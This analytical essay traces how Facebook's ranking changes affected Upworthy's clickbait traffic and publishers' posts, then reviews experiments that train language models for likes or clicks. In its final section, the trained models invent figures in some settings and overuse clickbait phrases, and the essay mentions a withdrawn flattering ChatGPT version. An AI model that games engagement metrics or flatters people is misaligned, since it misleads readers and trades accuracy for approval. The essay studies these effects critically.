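In November 2013, Upworthy's 225 articles drew 17 million likes, comments and shares on Facebook, according to NewsWhip data reported by Technology.ie. The Huffington Post's 18,060 articles drew 27 million. Upworthy averaged about 75,600 per article, compared with about 1,500 for the Huffington Post.

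Felix Salmon, a financial writer, tried to explain the gap in the Columbia Journalism Review in February 2014. CJR's *Viral math* (2014) multiplies four numbers to find how many new views each view of an article produces:

new views per view = share rate × friends per reader × chance that Facebook shows the post to a friend × click rate

Salmon began by supposing that Facebook showed every shared post to all of a reader's friends. If 1 per cent of readers share an article, each has 100 friends, and 10 per cent of those friends click, then each view produces 0.01 × 100 × 0.1 = 0.1 new views. An article that starts with 1,000 views gains 100 from the first round of sharing, 10 from the next, and about 111 in all. Doubling both the share rate and the click rate produces 0.02 × 100 × 0.2 = 0.4 new views per view and raises the total gain to about 667 views.

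When the number is above 1, each round of sharing is larger than the one before. In Salmon's example, 5 per cent of readers share the article with 200 friends each, and a quarter of those friends click, which gives 2.5. The first 1,000 views lead to 2,500, then 6,250. In theory this growth has no limit, but in practice it stops when most of the people likely to click have already seen the article.

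Facebook made such growth much harder by showing a shared post to only some of the sharer's friends, a limit Salmon called the "Facebook Throttle". Publishers couldn't set this limit, but he saw that they could influence it, because Facebook took clicks as a sign of what people wanted and showed heavily clicked posts more widely. A higher click rate therefore increased traffic both directly and by getting the post shown to more people.

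The table below keeps Salmon's 5 per cent share rate and 200 friends. The other figures are invented to show how much the loop could matter for an article that starts with 1,000 views.

| | Friends shown the post | Click rate | New views per view | Total views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain headline | 30% | 25% | 0.75 | 4,000 |
| Teasing headline, same ranking | 30% | 30% | 0.90 | 10,000 |
| Teasing headline, Facebook responds to the clicks | 33% | 30% | 0.99 | 100,000 |

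Salmon thought the loop depended on Facebook mistaking clicks on curiosity-gap headlines for a sign that readers wanted more of them. Someone who sees such a headline under a friend's name has to click to find out what the friend is talking about, so the click shows only that the headline left something out.

In Digiday's *Upworthy’s Eli Pariser on Facebook*, Pariser defends the headlines by saying that Upworthy wanted shares. He says the company sold no display ads and earned nothing from a click, so people had to like a story enough to pass it on, whereas copycats used the style to make money from the clicks themselves. Salmon's formula partly supports him, because a story that nobody shares doesn't spread. But the formula multiplies the click rate by the share rate, so a publisher whose disappointing stories are shared half as often can make up for it by doubling the click rate.

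Salmon predicted that Facebook would not tolerate this for long and that Upworthy's advantage was "certain to go away". The Columbia Journalism Review later recalled a precedent in search. Demand Media's low-quality posts ranked so high on Google that the company was worth $1.8 billion in 2011. Google then changed its ranking, and by August 2014 Demand Media's shares had lost 92 per cent of their value. Salmon was right about what Facebook would do but wrong about the timing, since Upworthy's traffic had already been falling for two months when he published.

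### What Facebook changed, 2013 to 2016

Facebook began trying to measure quality before the clickbait boom peaked. Kacholia's *Showing More High Quality Content* describes a change made in August 2013. The company surveyed thousands of people about posts from Pages, the accounts that organisations use on Facebook, with questions such as whether they trusted the source and whether a post seemed intended to game the ranking. Engineers used the answers to build software that scored posts on more than a thousand factors, such as how often people hid a Page's posts and whether its fans also followed Pages already known for quality.

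Facebook then tested the new ranking for one week on a random sample of 21 million users. They liked, commented on and shared the favoured posts more, and they hid fewer stories overall. The drop in hidden stories is a modest sign that people were happier. The rest of the test measured engagement, so Facebook was still judging a model meant to find quality mostly by the old proxy. Kacholia similarly advised publishers to "produce high quality content and optimize for engagement and reach", as if quality and engagement never conflicted.

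In December 2013 Facebook announced that it would show more articles and fewer meme photos. Kacholia and Ji (2013), in *Helping You Find More News to Talk About*, cite surveys in which people on average preferred links to good articles about current events, sport or shared interests over the latest meme. They also write that Facebook was paying closer attention to how often people using phones clicked on articles. Average referrals from Facebook to media sites had already risen by more than 170 per cent in a year, so publishers had good reason to study the announcement.

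Facebook told publishers little about how it recognised quality. Lars Backstrom, who managed News Feed, was more direct in an interview that Poynter quoted. He said Facebook judged quality "mostly at the source level" and agreed that it might rate one publisher high and another low. A publisher with a low rating could lose reach even when a story was good.

Facebook publicly addressed clickbait by name in August 2014. In *News Feed FYI*, El-Arini and Tang confirm the loop Salmon had described, in which teasing headlines won many clicks, so Facebook showed those posts to more people and higher in the feed. But when the company asked people what they wanted, 80 per cent of the time they preferred headlines that helped them decide whether to read the article. The post doesn't give the number of people asked or the wording of the question.

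The ranking would now use two more signals. One was whether people stayed away from Facebook for a while after clicking a story or came straight back. The other was how the number of clicks compared with the number of likes, comments and shares. A story that many people opened but few responded to would rank lower, which would directly penalize publishers who used teasing headlines to draw clicks to disappointing stories.

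Both signals have obvious gaps. A reader who finds the polling hours in the first line also comes straight back, and people are slow to "like" grim news. A Slate article republished in the NZ Herald reports that Facebook's Will Cathcart admitted likes, shares, comments and clicks had been an imperfect proxy. It gives the example of a thoughtful story about Ukraine losing out to a funny photo. Facebook was also starting to separate likes given before opening a story from likes given afterwards, which are a better test of whether the story delivered what its headline promised.

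Cathcart also described an ideal measure. Facebook had an average of about 1,500 posts to choose from each time someone logged in, and the "gold standard" would be to have that person rank them all by relevance. Nobody would do that, so Facebook used surveys, experiments and time spent away from Facebook. Even the ideal ranking would capture only what people find relevant to them, whereas a newspaper may want to tell them about a subject they would have ranked 900th.

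Two years later, Peysakhovich and Hendrix wrote in *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed* (August 2016) that the earlier change had helped but that Pages still relied on clickbait. This time Facebook looked at the headlines themselves. A team reviewed thousands of them, checking whether each exaggerated the article or withheld information needed to understand it. Facebook then used software to identify phrases that were common in clickbait and rare elsewhere, much as a spam filter does, and gave a lower ranking to posts from Pages and websites that kept using them.

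This was the most direct of the four changes, because it measured what the headline left out instead of inferring it from what readers did next. It was still a proxy, since a publisher could drop the stock phrases and go on withholding the facts. One Upworthy headline promised four interesting sentences and a fifth that "blew my mind", without mentioning that the video was about American health care. Pariser later gave the headline two out of ten. It would not have been hard to reword it to get past a phrase filter.

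### Upworthy's visitors

Upworthy gave its own monthly counts of unique visitors to Business Insider in 2013 and to NPR, the American public radio network, some years later.

| Month | Unique visitors, by Upworthy's count |
|---|---|
| September 2013 | 39.8 million |
| October 2013 | 46.7 million |
| November 2013 | 87 million |
| December 2013 | 68 million |
| January 2014 | 49 million |
| November 2014 | about 20 million |

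The first two figures come from Business Insider and the later ones from NPR's *Upworthy Was One Of The Hottest Sites Ever*. CJR's *The king of content* (2014) dates the peak of 87 million to December, but November is almost certainly right. Business Insider's *Facebook Changed How The News Feed Works* gives figures from Quantcast, a measurement company, that nearly match Upworthy's: almost 90 million in November, 67 million in December and 48 million in January.

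Another measurement company, comScore, published much lower numbers. Digiday's *Facebook withdrawal* reports that comScore counted 6 million visitors in August 2013 and 14 million in November, followed by a 51 per cent drop by January, which would leave about 7 million. Yet the Benton Institute's *Upworthy’s Traffic Is Still Headed Down. Blame Us, Not Facebook, Says Upworthy* (2014) gives a comScore figure of 10.7 million for April 2014 and calls it the lowest since the previous August. Digiday's *Upworthy goes clickbait-free* gives nearly 29 million for that summer and 13.3 million for May 2015. These figures cannot all come from one consistent series. Perhaps comScore included phones in some reports and not in others. The percentage drop from November to January is usable because it comes from a single report, but a gap between a comScore figure and one of Upworthy's own is not evidence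 of a decline.

By Upworthy's count, the site lost 67 million monthly visitors between its peak and November 2014. It had already lost 38 million by January 2014, seven months before Facebook announced its change to reduce clickbait. That change may have contributed to the later losses, but it can't have started the decline.

### Was it the ranking?

The best evidence that Facebook caused clickbait's early decline is how suddenly it came. In *No, Facebook does not just “show people what they want”*, Stein, who worked at Upworthy, recalls that the site's traffic halved overnight on 19 December 2013. Adam Mordecai, one of Upworthy's first employees, told Gizmodo that he remembered the moment when he "couldn't get into the matrix anymore".

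Stein's date fits the monthly figures fairly well. If traffic had stayed at November's level until 18 December and then halved, December's average would have been 79 per cent of November's, and it was actually 78 per cent. January's would have been 50 per cent, and it was 56. The comparison is only rough because unique visitors don't add up day by day as page views do, and a steady decline through December could produce similar totals. Upworthy's daily logs would show whether the drop was sudden or gradual.

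Traffic also fell at other sites that relied on Facebook. Digiday's comScore figures show Elite Daily down 47 per cent between November and January, and Vice down 22 per cent. Andrew Lipsman of comScore did not think seasonal changes could explain drops of 30 per cent. Meanwhile, BuzzFeed grew from 22.6 million visitors to 26 million. Mental Floss passed 10 million in January, and Poynter (2014) described Facebook as the magazine's most dramatic recent source of growth. These simultaneous gains and losses are what one would expect if Facebook had started to favour some sources over others. Upworthy could have lost traffic this way without being penalised, because with 1,500 posts competing for the top of each feed, moving some publishers up moves others down.

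ViralNova used the same kind of headline as Upworthy, yet it rose to third place among Facebook publishers in January, according to NewsWhip's *The Biggest Facebook Publishers of January 2014* (2014). Upworthy's likes, comments and shares nearly halved that month, from 10.8 million to 5.7 million. Part of ViralNova's success came from one guide to "life hacks" that people shared more than 660,000 times. Still, if Facebook was trying to suppress curiosity-gap headlines that winter, it did so very unevenly.

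According to comScore's data, Facebook sent Upworthy much less traffic in January than in December, but Facebook's share of the site's traffic stayed about the same, so visits from elsewhere must have fallen as well. If 60 of every 100 visits had come from Facebook and a ranking change had halved only those, Facebook's share would have dropped to 43 per cent. Facebook could still have caused the fall in other visits, if people who found stories there then shared them by email or Twitter, but there may have been other causes.

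### A spike, tired readers or a choice

Koechley gave a simpler explanation, telling Business Insider in February 2014 that November had been "a huge crazy spike of a month" and that the company had expected less afterwards. An article on HuffPost gave the same explanation and named two enormous hits, one about what nine out of ten Americans get wrong and one about a forensic artist. In early November, though, Upworthy had told Business Insider that its growth came from a variety of posts, not from one or two mega-hits. Both accounts could be true if the two hits took off later in November.

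The spike explains much of the first fall. January's 49 million was still above October's 46.7 million, so traffic had only returned to about its level before the site's best month. The spike does not explain why traffic kept falling to 20 million, half of September's level.

HuffPost also argued that a ranking change should have hurt all viral sites alike, but that Distractify, a close imitator of Upworthy, had grown between November and December. Business Insider reported that Distractify had declined. Even if HuffPost was right about Distractify, its argument holds only if Facebook treated all such sites the same, and Backstrom had said that Facebook judged each one separately.

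Digiday suggested that readers may have tired of the style, which is consistent with the long fall in click rates as Upworthy aged. But readers would tire gradually, so fatigue doesn't explain a sudden drop. NewsWhip's *The Biggest Facebook Publishers of February 2014* (2014) also reports that Upworthy recovered about 2 million interactions in February, which fatigue alone would not predict. Fatigue is more likely to explain the slide later in 2014.

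Upworthy's leaders said at the time that some of the loss was deliberate. Koechley said the company had used the headroom from November to "raise the bar", running fewer uplifting stories that had nothing to do with inequality, discrimination or injustice. That spring Pariser called the continuing decline both Upworthy's own fault and a choice. If so, some of the fall came from the company taking its mission more seriously, and an auditor should count that part in Upworthy's favour.

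Upworthy kept up its output at first. It posted 246 items in December, slightly more than NewsWhip had counted in November, but likes, comments and shares per item fell from about 75,600 to 43,800. A change in subject matter could have caused that drop. Upworthy also had reasons to play down its dependence on Facebook, since it began selling advertising in April 2014. By 2017, Pariser was putting much of the blame on Facebook, telling NPR that it had wanted to promote its own content over other people's. O'Leary, the editorial director, was less sure. She told Ingram (2015), in *Upworthy pivoted, and you’ll never guess what happened next*, that changes had affected traffic "both in bad ways and in good ways" and that she couldn't attribute the fall to any one of them.

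Salmon's formula shows why view totals can't be used to tell which of these accounts is right. Take the teasing headline in the middle row of the table, with 10,000 views. The total drops to about 5,000 if Facebook shows the post to 26.7 per cent of friends instead of 30. It drops just as far if the ranking stays the same but readers tire and the click rate slips from 30 per cent to 26.7, or if sharing falls slightly after a switch to gloomier subjects. A site that relies on sharing can lose half its audience through a fall of about 11 per cent in any one of these rates.

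Telling them apart would require Facebook's daily records of how often it showed Upworthy's posts and how often people clicked when it did. The order of the declines matters because a fall in clicks would soon lead Facebook to show the posts less. The ranking was responsible if the showings dropped before the click rate, and readers were if the order was reversed. Facebook has never published those records. Based on the public evidence, a ranking change in December combined with an exceptional November seems the most likely explanation for the first two months. The rest of 2014 is harder to explain and probably had several causes.

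### Did users want clickbait?

Stein says most people liked Upworthy's stories, stayed with them, shared them and came back. He disputes that Facebook was rescuing its users, and says its executives acted on media critics' complaints instead. But according to Facebook's engineers, as reported by NPR, people clicked on such headlines a lot but didn't stay long or share much.

At least some of Upworthy's hits fit Stein's account better. The video about a teenage musician dying of cancer had 15 million page views and more than 2.8 million Facebook shares, according to CJR. That is about 19 shares for every 100 views, compared with 1 in Salmon's basic example. The video would have done well in a test that compared clicks with sharing. But it was one of the site's greatest successes, so it is weak evidence about the typical post. Stein also calls his own view slanted.

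Upworthy and Facebook may also have been measuring different people. Upworthy could count the readers who enjoyed a story and shared it, but very few of the people who saw an Upworthy headline clicked on it. The rest left no trace on Upworthy's site, and only Facebook could ask them whether the headline had irritated them.

Upworthy's staff responded to the drop by trying to work out what Facebook wanted. An editor told Gizmodo that they resized thumbnails and drew arrows on images. Then one of the data staff worked out that the ranking now favoured posts with proper sentences, and within 24 hours everyone was writing long-form pieces. In early 2016 the company laid off 14 people and turned to video. One editor said, "Facebook's telling us to do video, so we do video."

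## Testing whether changes at Facebook altered what publishers posted

Upworthy's staff said they changed their work to suit Facebook, but one site's recollections aren't enough to establish whether publishers in general did the same. Researchers have since studied larger samples. Some measured reach, others what publishers posted, and a few what journalists reported. A ranking change affects reach directly, but it affects posts only if publishers react to it, and reporting only if they react by choosing different stories to cover.

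### Why a before-and-after comparison is not enough

Publishers' income, readers and competitors were all changing while Facebook adjusted its feed. Capozza, Haaland and colleagues (2026), in *News Consumption in the Digital Age*, report that American newspapers' advertising revenue fell from about $49 billion in 2005 to under $10 billion in 2022. Lost income can change coverage on its own. When the classified-ads site Craigslist spread across the United States, the local papers that relied most on such ads cut staff and covered less local politics. In Norway, the spread of broadband also reduced newspapers' revenue, but local outlets there cut tabloid content and ran more serious news. A researcher who saw a newspaper's coverage change in 2014 therefore couldn't assume that Facebook was responsible.

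Comparing a newspaper's Facebook posts with its print edition is one way to separate these causes. The same company produces both in the same week, with the same budget and the same events to cover, but Facebook ranks only the posts. Suppose a newspaper posts 100 political stories a month on Facebook before a ranking change and 150 afterwards, while the number in print rises from 400 to 480 because an election is near. Without the ranking change, the Facebook count would presumably also have risen by a fifth, to 120. The estimated effect is the rise from 120 to 150, which is 25 per cent rather than 50. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

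The estimate will be wrong if something else affected only one of the two channels. A newspaper that hired its first social media editor that month would have posted more even without the change in Facebook's ranking, but the comparison would attribute that increase to the ranking. The estimate will also be too small if editors noticed what did well on Facebook and put more of it in print, because both counts would then rise.

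Another online channel can also serve as the comparison. Twitter began selecting tweets by algorithm in March 2016, and Erwan Dujeancourt and Marcel Garz compared German newspapers' tweets with the same newspapers' Facebook posts. *The effects of algorithmic content selection on user engagement with news on Twitter* (2024) reports that likes rose by 20 per cent and retweets by 15 per cent within 30 days. Sensationalist stories gained more than quality news, which gave editors a reason to tweet more of them. These results cover only users' responses, so they don't show whether editors acted on the new incentive.

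### More political news from German newspapers

The clearest sign that publishers changed what they posted comes from Germany. Garz and Szucs, in *Algorithmic selection and supply of political news on Facebook* (2023), compared newspapers' Facebook posts with their print editions around December 2013 and August 2014, when Facebook changed its ranking to favour informative posts. The number of posts about substantive political issues rose by about 30 per cent relative to print.

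The extra posts were politically balanced, except that newspapers gave disproportionately more coverage to the Left Party, which their posts had previously neglected. As a result, each newspaper's posts became about half a standard deviation less concentrated on a few political viewpoints.

This is drift in reverse, since newspapers posted more of the news they say they exist to provide after Facebook changed what it rewarded. It doesn't follow that their editors had become more committed to informing people, because editors who adjust their posts to suit a ranking will also post worse material if the ranking deteriorates.

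Some of the 30 per cent increase might have happened without the change at Facebook, which was rapidly becoming a bigger source of readers at the time. Newspapers may have been putting more work into their pages anyway, and a comparison with print would not remove that effect. The number of posts on political issues is also a poor guide to whether each post was accurate or had an informative headline. And because newspapers can post stories they have already written for print, the increase could have happened without any extra reporting.

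### Headlines after Facebook cut political content

On 19 July 2022 Facebook announced that it had reduced the amount of political content in users' feeds. Shen (2025), in *Platforms as Editors*, used this announcement to test whether American newspapers reworded their headlines for Facebook. Shen matched the print and online versions of articles from eleven newspapers by comparing their opening text, then linked them to the newspapers' Facebook posts.

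Shen scored each headline for political slant, based on whether its phrases were more typical of Democrats or Republicans in Congress, then measured the gap between each post's score and that of its print headline. In the three weeks before the announcement, the gap was 0.71 points larger for each additional point of slant in the print headline, compared with 0.41 points in the three weeks after. Average views per post fell by 27 per cent, from about 100,000 to 73,000. Shen detected no change in the number of posts, their emotional tone or the proportion of viewers who commented or shared.

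Shen concludes that newspapers had been adding slant to win views and moderated their framing when slant no longer won them. It is plausible that newspapers added slant for views, but the regressions do not show that posts became more neutral. In another regression, posts with slanted print headlines became more slanted after the announcement, relative to posts with neutral print headlines. Each point of slant in the print headline was associated with 0.34 points of slant in the post before the announcement and 0.62 points after. Editors seem to have stuck more closely to the print wording, whatever its slant, which fits Shen's other suggestion that rewriting a headline for Facebook was no longer worth the effort.

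The design also misses the most common kind of added slant. From 2017 to 2024, when only one of an article's two headlines had a slanted score, it was the online one 77 per cent of the time. In those cases, the regression treats the story as unpolitical and uses it as part of the comparison group because its print headline was neutral.

The scoring is another weakness. In about nine in ten pairs, both headlines scored zero, so the result depends on a small minority. In one of Shen's examples, a New York Times story about health care, the online headline was "Republicans' 4-Step Plan to Repeal the Affordable Care Act" and scored −7.17, which is strongly left-leaning. The print headline replaced "Repeal the Affordable Care Act" with "Dismantling the Care Act" and scored zero, though few readers would think the online version was more partisan.

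The effect was also smaller over four weeks than over three. Facebook had been testing the change on some users since early 2021, so the weeks before the announcement were not a clean baseline. It seems reasonable to conclude that publishers changed their headline wording in response to Facebook, at least briefly, but the direction of that change remains unclear.

Using a mathematical model of users, Facebook and publishers, Shen estimates that removing the ranking's own bias towards slant would eliminate about 90 per cent of the slant that could be eliminated. This estimate comes from a simulation that relies on simplifications, such as dividing users into left, right and centre. The model also suggests that newspapers wanted views, and cared about comments and shares only because Facebook used them to decide who saw a post. This second result is more useful to an auditor.

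### Which publishers lost traffic

Studies of traffic show whom a ranking change hurt, and so who had the most reason to respond. In December 2017 Facebook demoted "engagement bait", posts that urge people to like, share, comment or vote so that the post will spread further. Chiou and Tucker (2025), in *Algorithms and Online News*, compared visits to 136 news sites from Facebook with visits to the same sites from Twitter, which had not changed its ranking. Facebook referrals fell by 14 per cent relative to Twitter. (The paper also gives the figure as 24 per cent, through an arithmetic slip.)

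Referrals to the newest quarter of the sites dropped by about 37 per cent, while older sites showed no clear change. Chiou and Tucker suggest that young sites without loyal readers had relied more on such tactics. Sites that were good at attracting traffic from search engines recovered by January. They may have found better ways to interest people, or other tricks that Facebook hadn't yet demoted. Chiou and Tucker can't tell which, because they counted visits and did not look at posts.

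The 14 per cent figure is shaky in any case, because it is significant only at the 10 per cent level and the data include just two months before the change. Between those two months, October and November, Facebook referrals fell by about 20 per cent relative to Twitter. Chance could explain that drop, as the paper says, but it is larger than the effect the paper attributes to Facebook a month later.

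Chiou and Tucker found no detectable effect from the better-known change of January 2018, which favoured posts from friends and family. Their best estimate is a 4 per cent fall, with a margin of error from a 19 per cent fall to a 14 per cent rise. An average can also hide large losses at individual sites such as Slate.

European publishers' experience of the January 2018 change varied just as much. For *Private Sector News, Social Media Distribution, and Algorithm Change* (2018), Cornia, Sehl and colleagues interviewed 21 editors and managers at 12 newspapers and broadcasters in six countries, and collected data on the outlets' posts. Likes, comments and shares fell by 9 per cent on average. They fell by almost a third at Le Monde and the French news channel LCI, but rose at The Times of London and Gazeta Wyborcza in Poland. Outlets that increased their activity on Facebook generally lost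 less, partly because more posts bring more likes even if each post does worse.

The interviews help explain why publishers responded differently. Those that depended on advertising mainly wanted Facebook to send visitors to their sites, while those that depended on subscriptions wanted it to find them new subscribers and often paid to promote posts to do so. Le Monde got just under 10 per cent of its traffic from Facebook, so it could survive losing even a large share of those visits. Upworthy relied on Facebook much more and had far less freedom to ignore a change. Cornia and colleagues had no comparison group, and they acknowledge that they couldn't control for many outside factors. Google, a rival source of traffic to publishers, supported the research.

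### Ten years of The Guardian

Most of these studies cover a few weeks or months around one or two changes. *The News Feed is not a Black Box* (McNally and Bastos, 2025) covers a single newspaper over a decade, using about a million Guardian articles and a timeline of changes to Facebook's ranking between 2011 and 2020. A research summary with the same title reports 52 changes and 576,673 articles with usable Facebook data.

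The researchers coded each change at Facebook by its importance and by whether it favoured or disfavoured trusted news. Then they tested whether the timeline of changes helped to predict how many likes, comments and shares Guardian articles would receive, beyond what past engagement predicted. This is called a Granger causality test, although it tests for prediction and can't prove causation. The timeline helped to predict engagement with hard news about 19 days later, but not with opinion, sport, arts or lifestyle articles. That delay is plausible, because companies usually introduce software changes to a few users at a time.

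The statistical evidence is modest. The result for hard news has a p-value of 0.033, but with five sections tested, the chance of at least one passing the usual 5 per cent threshold by luck is about 23 per cent. In *Auditing Facebook Algorithms*, an earlier account of the project, McNally and Bastos (2022) note that many articles from before 2014 were missing from the Facebook data. They also found that two-thirds of the unusual spikes and dips in engagement with news came in 2016, mostly in June, and linked them to Facebook's decision that month to give friends' posts more priority. The Brexit referendum was also held that month, and it is at least as good an explanation for unusual engagement with a British newspaper.

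The study measures engagement, a rough guide to reach. The Guardian's editors may have changed what they wrote in response to any of the 52 changes, or none.

### The fall in news on Facebook after 2021

The largest change in reach came later. In February 2021 Facebook announced tests to reduce political content, and by July 2022 it had extended the reduction to users worldwide. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* reports that reactions to a typical post by an American news organisation fell 78 per cent, from about 2,400 in the year before March 2021 to about 520 between June 2023 and April 2024.

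The paper attributes the fall to Facebook's demotion of news. The news organisations posted about as often as before, and Facebook's American user base was stable. Visits to a subset of the organisations' own websites also held up, so people had not simply lost interest. The paper compares the news organisations' pages with 21 non-news pages, such as those of Walmart, Netflix and the National Football League, where reactions to posts rose by 78 per cent over the same period.

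Those pages are an imperfect comparison because in 2021 a dramatic presidency ended and the pandemic began to ease, which could have made people less keen to react to news and more interested in sport and restaurants. The paper also matches turning points in the data to announcements by Facebook. It lists 399 of them over about nine years, or one every eight days, so almost any date will be close to one, though the paper concentrates on the most relevant.

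Reactions are also only a rough measure of how many people saw a post. Shen's data include views for 23 news outlets and 11 political commentators, and these show the same pattern. The figures below are calculated from Shen's totals.

| | April 2017 to April 2022 | May 2022 to December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views per news post | 219,000 | 56,000 | −75% |
| Views per other post | 245,000 | 144,000 | −41% |
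| News posts per month | 16,300 | 15,200 | −7% |

The same pages' other posts also lost views, so not all of the loss was specific to news. If news posts had lost only as much as the rest, they would have averaged about 129,000 views, more than twice the actual figure. A gap that large is hard to explain without the ranking.

The last row is surprising because publishers lost three-quarters of their views per news post but cut the number of posts by only 7 per cent. Posting a link takes almost no effort once the article is written, so publishers had little to gain from stopping. An auditor who counted posts would conclude that they had barely reacted to Facebook. It would be better to check for changes in wording, story choice or the number of staff assigned to Facebook.

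The demotion of news also differed from the changes that Garz and Szucs studied. Publishers could have learned from those changes that informative stories increased their reach, but the demotion gave them no reason to post anything better, because it reduced the reach of news regardless of quality. Low-quality outlets lost the most reactions, but only because they had started with more. Outlets of every quality ended up at about the same low level. When Facebook ended the policy in January 2025, reactions recovered at low- and medium-quality outlets but not at the best ones.

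### From posts to reporting

None of these studies shows that a change at Facebook altered which events journalists investigated. Evidence that distribution and pay can have this effect comes from other settings.

In Russia, a 2016 law made news aggregators liable for what they cited, and Yandex, the country's largest, halved its references to independent outlets. *Platform Power in News Aggregation* (Simonov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) estimates that filling all five top positions on Yandex for a day had brought an outlet about 380,000 extra visitors. Outlets that Yandex removed stopped tailoring headlines to its algorithm and also changed the articles themselves, which became longer. The longer articles could be an improvement if the outlets had been keeping them short to suit the algorithm, although length is poor evidence of quality. Independent outlets in Russia were also under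 political pressure, which may have affected what they wrote.

A field experiment avoids that problem, because the researchers decide who faces which incentive. Capozza and colleagues describe one at a Kenyan news outlet, where some journalists were paid by the click and others by the article. Those paid by the click reported less local news and more attention-grabbing political stories, and used less positive language. This is direct evidence that a metric can change what journalists cover, at least when it determines their pay.

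Facebook's influence on reporting was usually less direct than that, since it did not pay the journalists. Capozza and colleagues also cite research finding that, among equally newsworthy stories, those that got more attention on social media went on to get more coverage in the mainstream news. The effect was stronger at outlets that relied on advertising. To test whether a Facebook ranking change also affected coverage, researchers would have to compare everything a newsroom published, not only what it posted on Facebook, with the output of newsrooms that got few readers from Facebook.

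## Reproducing the drift in experiments with language models

The Kenyan experiment required researchers to set journalists' pay, which few newsrooms would allow for long. Language models are easier to experiment on because researchers can write down the purpose in advance, set the reward themselves and rerun the training from the same starting point. An auditor of Upworthy has to infer the purpose from launch posts and interviews, and cannot test how the site would have developed in 2013 without Facebook.

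### Training models to win likes

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches, election speeches and social media posts about the news.

For the news task, each model received 1,024 articles and an instruction to write posts "aimed at getting the most likes, while staying faithful to the facts". The instruction included both a proxy metric, likes, and part of a purpose, faithfulness to the facts. The model wrote two posts about each article, and 20 simulated readers chose which one to like. Every reader was the same OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, playing a different character. The published examples include Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

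El and Zou discarded the less popular post and trained the model to write more like the other one. In a second training method, the model also learned to predict readers' comments on both posts. On 1,024 new articles, Qwen trained with the second method beat the untrained Qwen 57.5 per cent of the time, and Llama trained the same way beat the untrained Llama 52.4 per cent of the time. GPT-4o, a larger model, then checked the posts for disinformation and for encouragement of unsafe or illegal acts.

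| Share of posts flagged | Untrained | Trained on winners | Trained on winners and comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, disinformation | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Llama, disinformation | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
| Qwen, unsafe encouragement | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% |
| Llama, unsafe encouragement | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |

The paper's abstract reports 188.6 per cent more disinformation for Qwen. That figure is correct, but it represents a rise from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. Qwen's rate after training was still lower than Llama's before training. Llama's posts became more popular while its disinformation rate fell. The paper averages the four percentage changes in disinformation to get a rise of 71 per cent, which is that high mostly because Qwen started so low. The average change in the share of posts flagged is half a percentage point.

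The other two tasks gave more consistent results. The share of election speeches with charged populist language rose from 26.7 to about 30 per cent for Qwen, and from 23 to as much as 25 per cent for Llama. Misleading sales pitches also became more common in both models, but stayed below 3 per cent.

### What the judge and the simulated readers could miss

The disinformation check flagged a post only if it contained numbers that were missing from the article. It caught a post that gave a bombing's death toll as 80 when the article gave it as at least 78. But it would pass a post that distorted the story without using numbers, or one that withheld the death toll to make people click, which is closer to what newsrooms did. It could also flag a correct figure that the model had learned elsewhere.

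El and Zou compared 20 of GPT-4o's disinformation labels on posts with their own and disagreed with two. Such a small sample can't rule out a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, which would account for about ten of the 17 posts by untrained Qwen that GPT-4o flagged. El and Zou also ran each check three times, but this measures how consistently GPT-4o labels posts, not whether repeating the training would give the same result.

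A second set of experiments gives some idea of how stable the results are. El and Zou replaced the characters with bare profiles listing age, sex, education, income and whether the person lived in a city. Untrained Qwen's disinformation rate was 2.70 per cent, compared with 1.66 in the first set, even though it had learned from neither audience. The rate fell to 2.38 per cent with the first kind of training and rose to 4.79 with the second. Llama's rate fell with both. Populist language and misleading sales pitches still increased on average, while unsafe encouragement fell slightly. Training for likes can evidently make a model invent more numbers, but whether it does depends on the model, the training method and the audience.

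The simulated readers saw each pair of posts once and could not look up a fact, grow tired of a style or stop visiting. El and Zou tested only the sales pitches on real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's version in 56.2 per cent of 925 choices. Training a model on real people's approval can also go wrong, as OpenAI found in 2025 when it withdrew an overly flattering version of ChatGPT.

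Simulated readers may also have different tastes from real ones. Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, tested this on 2,892 pairs of Upworthy headlines, each pair from the same test and with a clear difference in clicks. When they asked an untrained model of about the same size as El and Zou's which headline it would click, it picked the real winner 53.7 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. It favoured headlines with question marks, which lost more often. Claude Opus 5.5, a commercial model from Anthropic, did better at 72.1 per cent but still underestimated how much question marks hurt. Jung and An did not test GPT-4o mini, so its biases are unknown, but a post that 20 copies of one model prefer may still fail with a real audience.

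### Headline writers trained on Upworthy's clicks

After Jung and An trained the small model on Upworthy's earlier tests, it picked the winner in 86.5 per cent of the same pairs. They left out the period when Upworthy's random assignment was probably faulty. The model predicts clicks and does not write headlines, but a newsroom could use one like it to score a thousand drafts without showing any to a reader. That would apply far more optimisation pressure than choosing the best of 25 headlines, as in the earlier calculation. *LOLA* (2024) combines such predictions with live testing, so that a site shows weak headlines to fewer visitors.

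Other researchers have trained models to write the headlines. Wang, Sudhir and Zhou (2025) propose a method for this in *Why it Works*. They also used the ordinary method, which shows a model pairs of headlines from Upworthy's tests and makes it more likely to write the winner than the loser. After this training, the share of generated headlines containing the word "shocking" rose from 0.7 to 43.7 per cent, according to *From What Works to Why It Works*. Sudhir (2026), in *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait*, reports that clickbait phrases became 10 to 25 times as common and that rarer words disappeared.

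This is the closest laboratory parallel to Upworthy's history, because the reward came from real visitors' clicks. It is also an extremal failure. Upworthy's visitors presumably never saw a site on which nearly half the headlines were "shocking", so we can't tell from their clicks how they would have responded to one. A human curator would probably have noticed the repetition long before it reached that level.

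To prevent this, Wang and colleagues have a second model compare winning and losing headlines and propose reasons for the difference. They keep the reasons that improve the generated headlines and include them in the training. Human raters preferred the results, and the headlines' vocabulary stayed varied. But one of the example reasons is the curiosity gap. The method can remove a crude habit like overusing "shocking" and still teach a model to withhold the main fact, because it optimizes for engagement.

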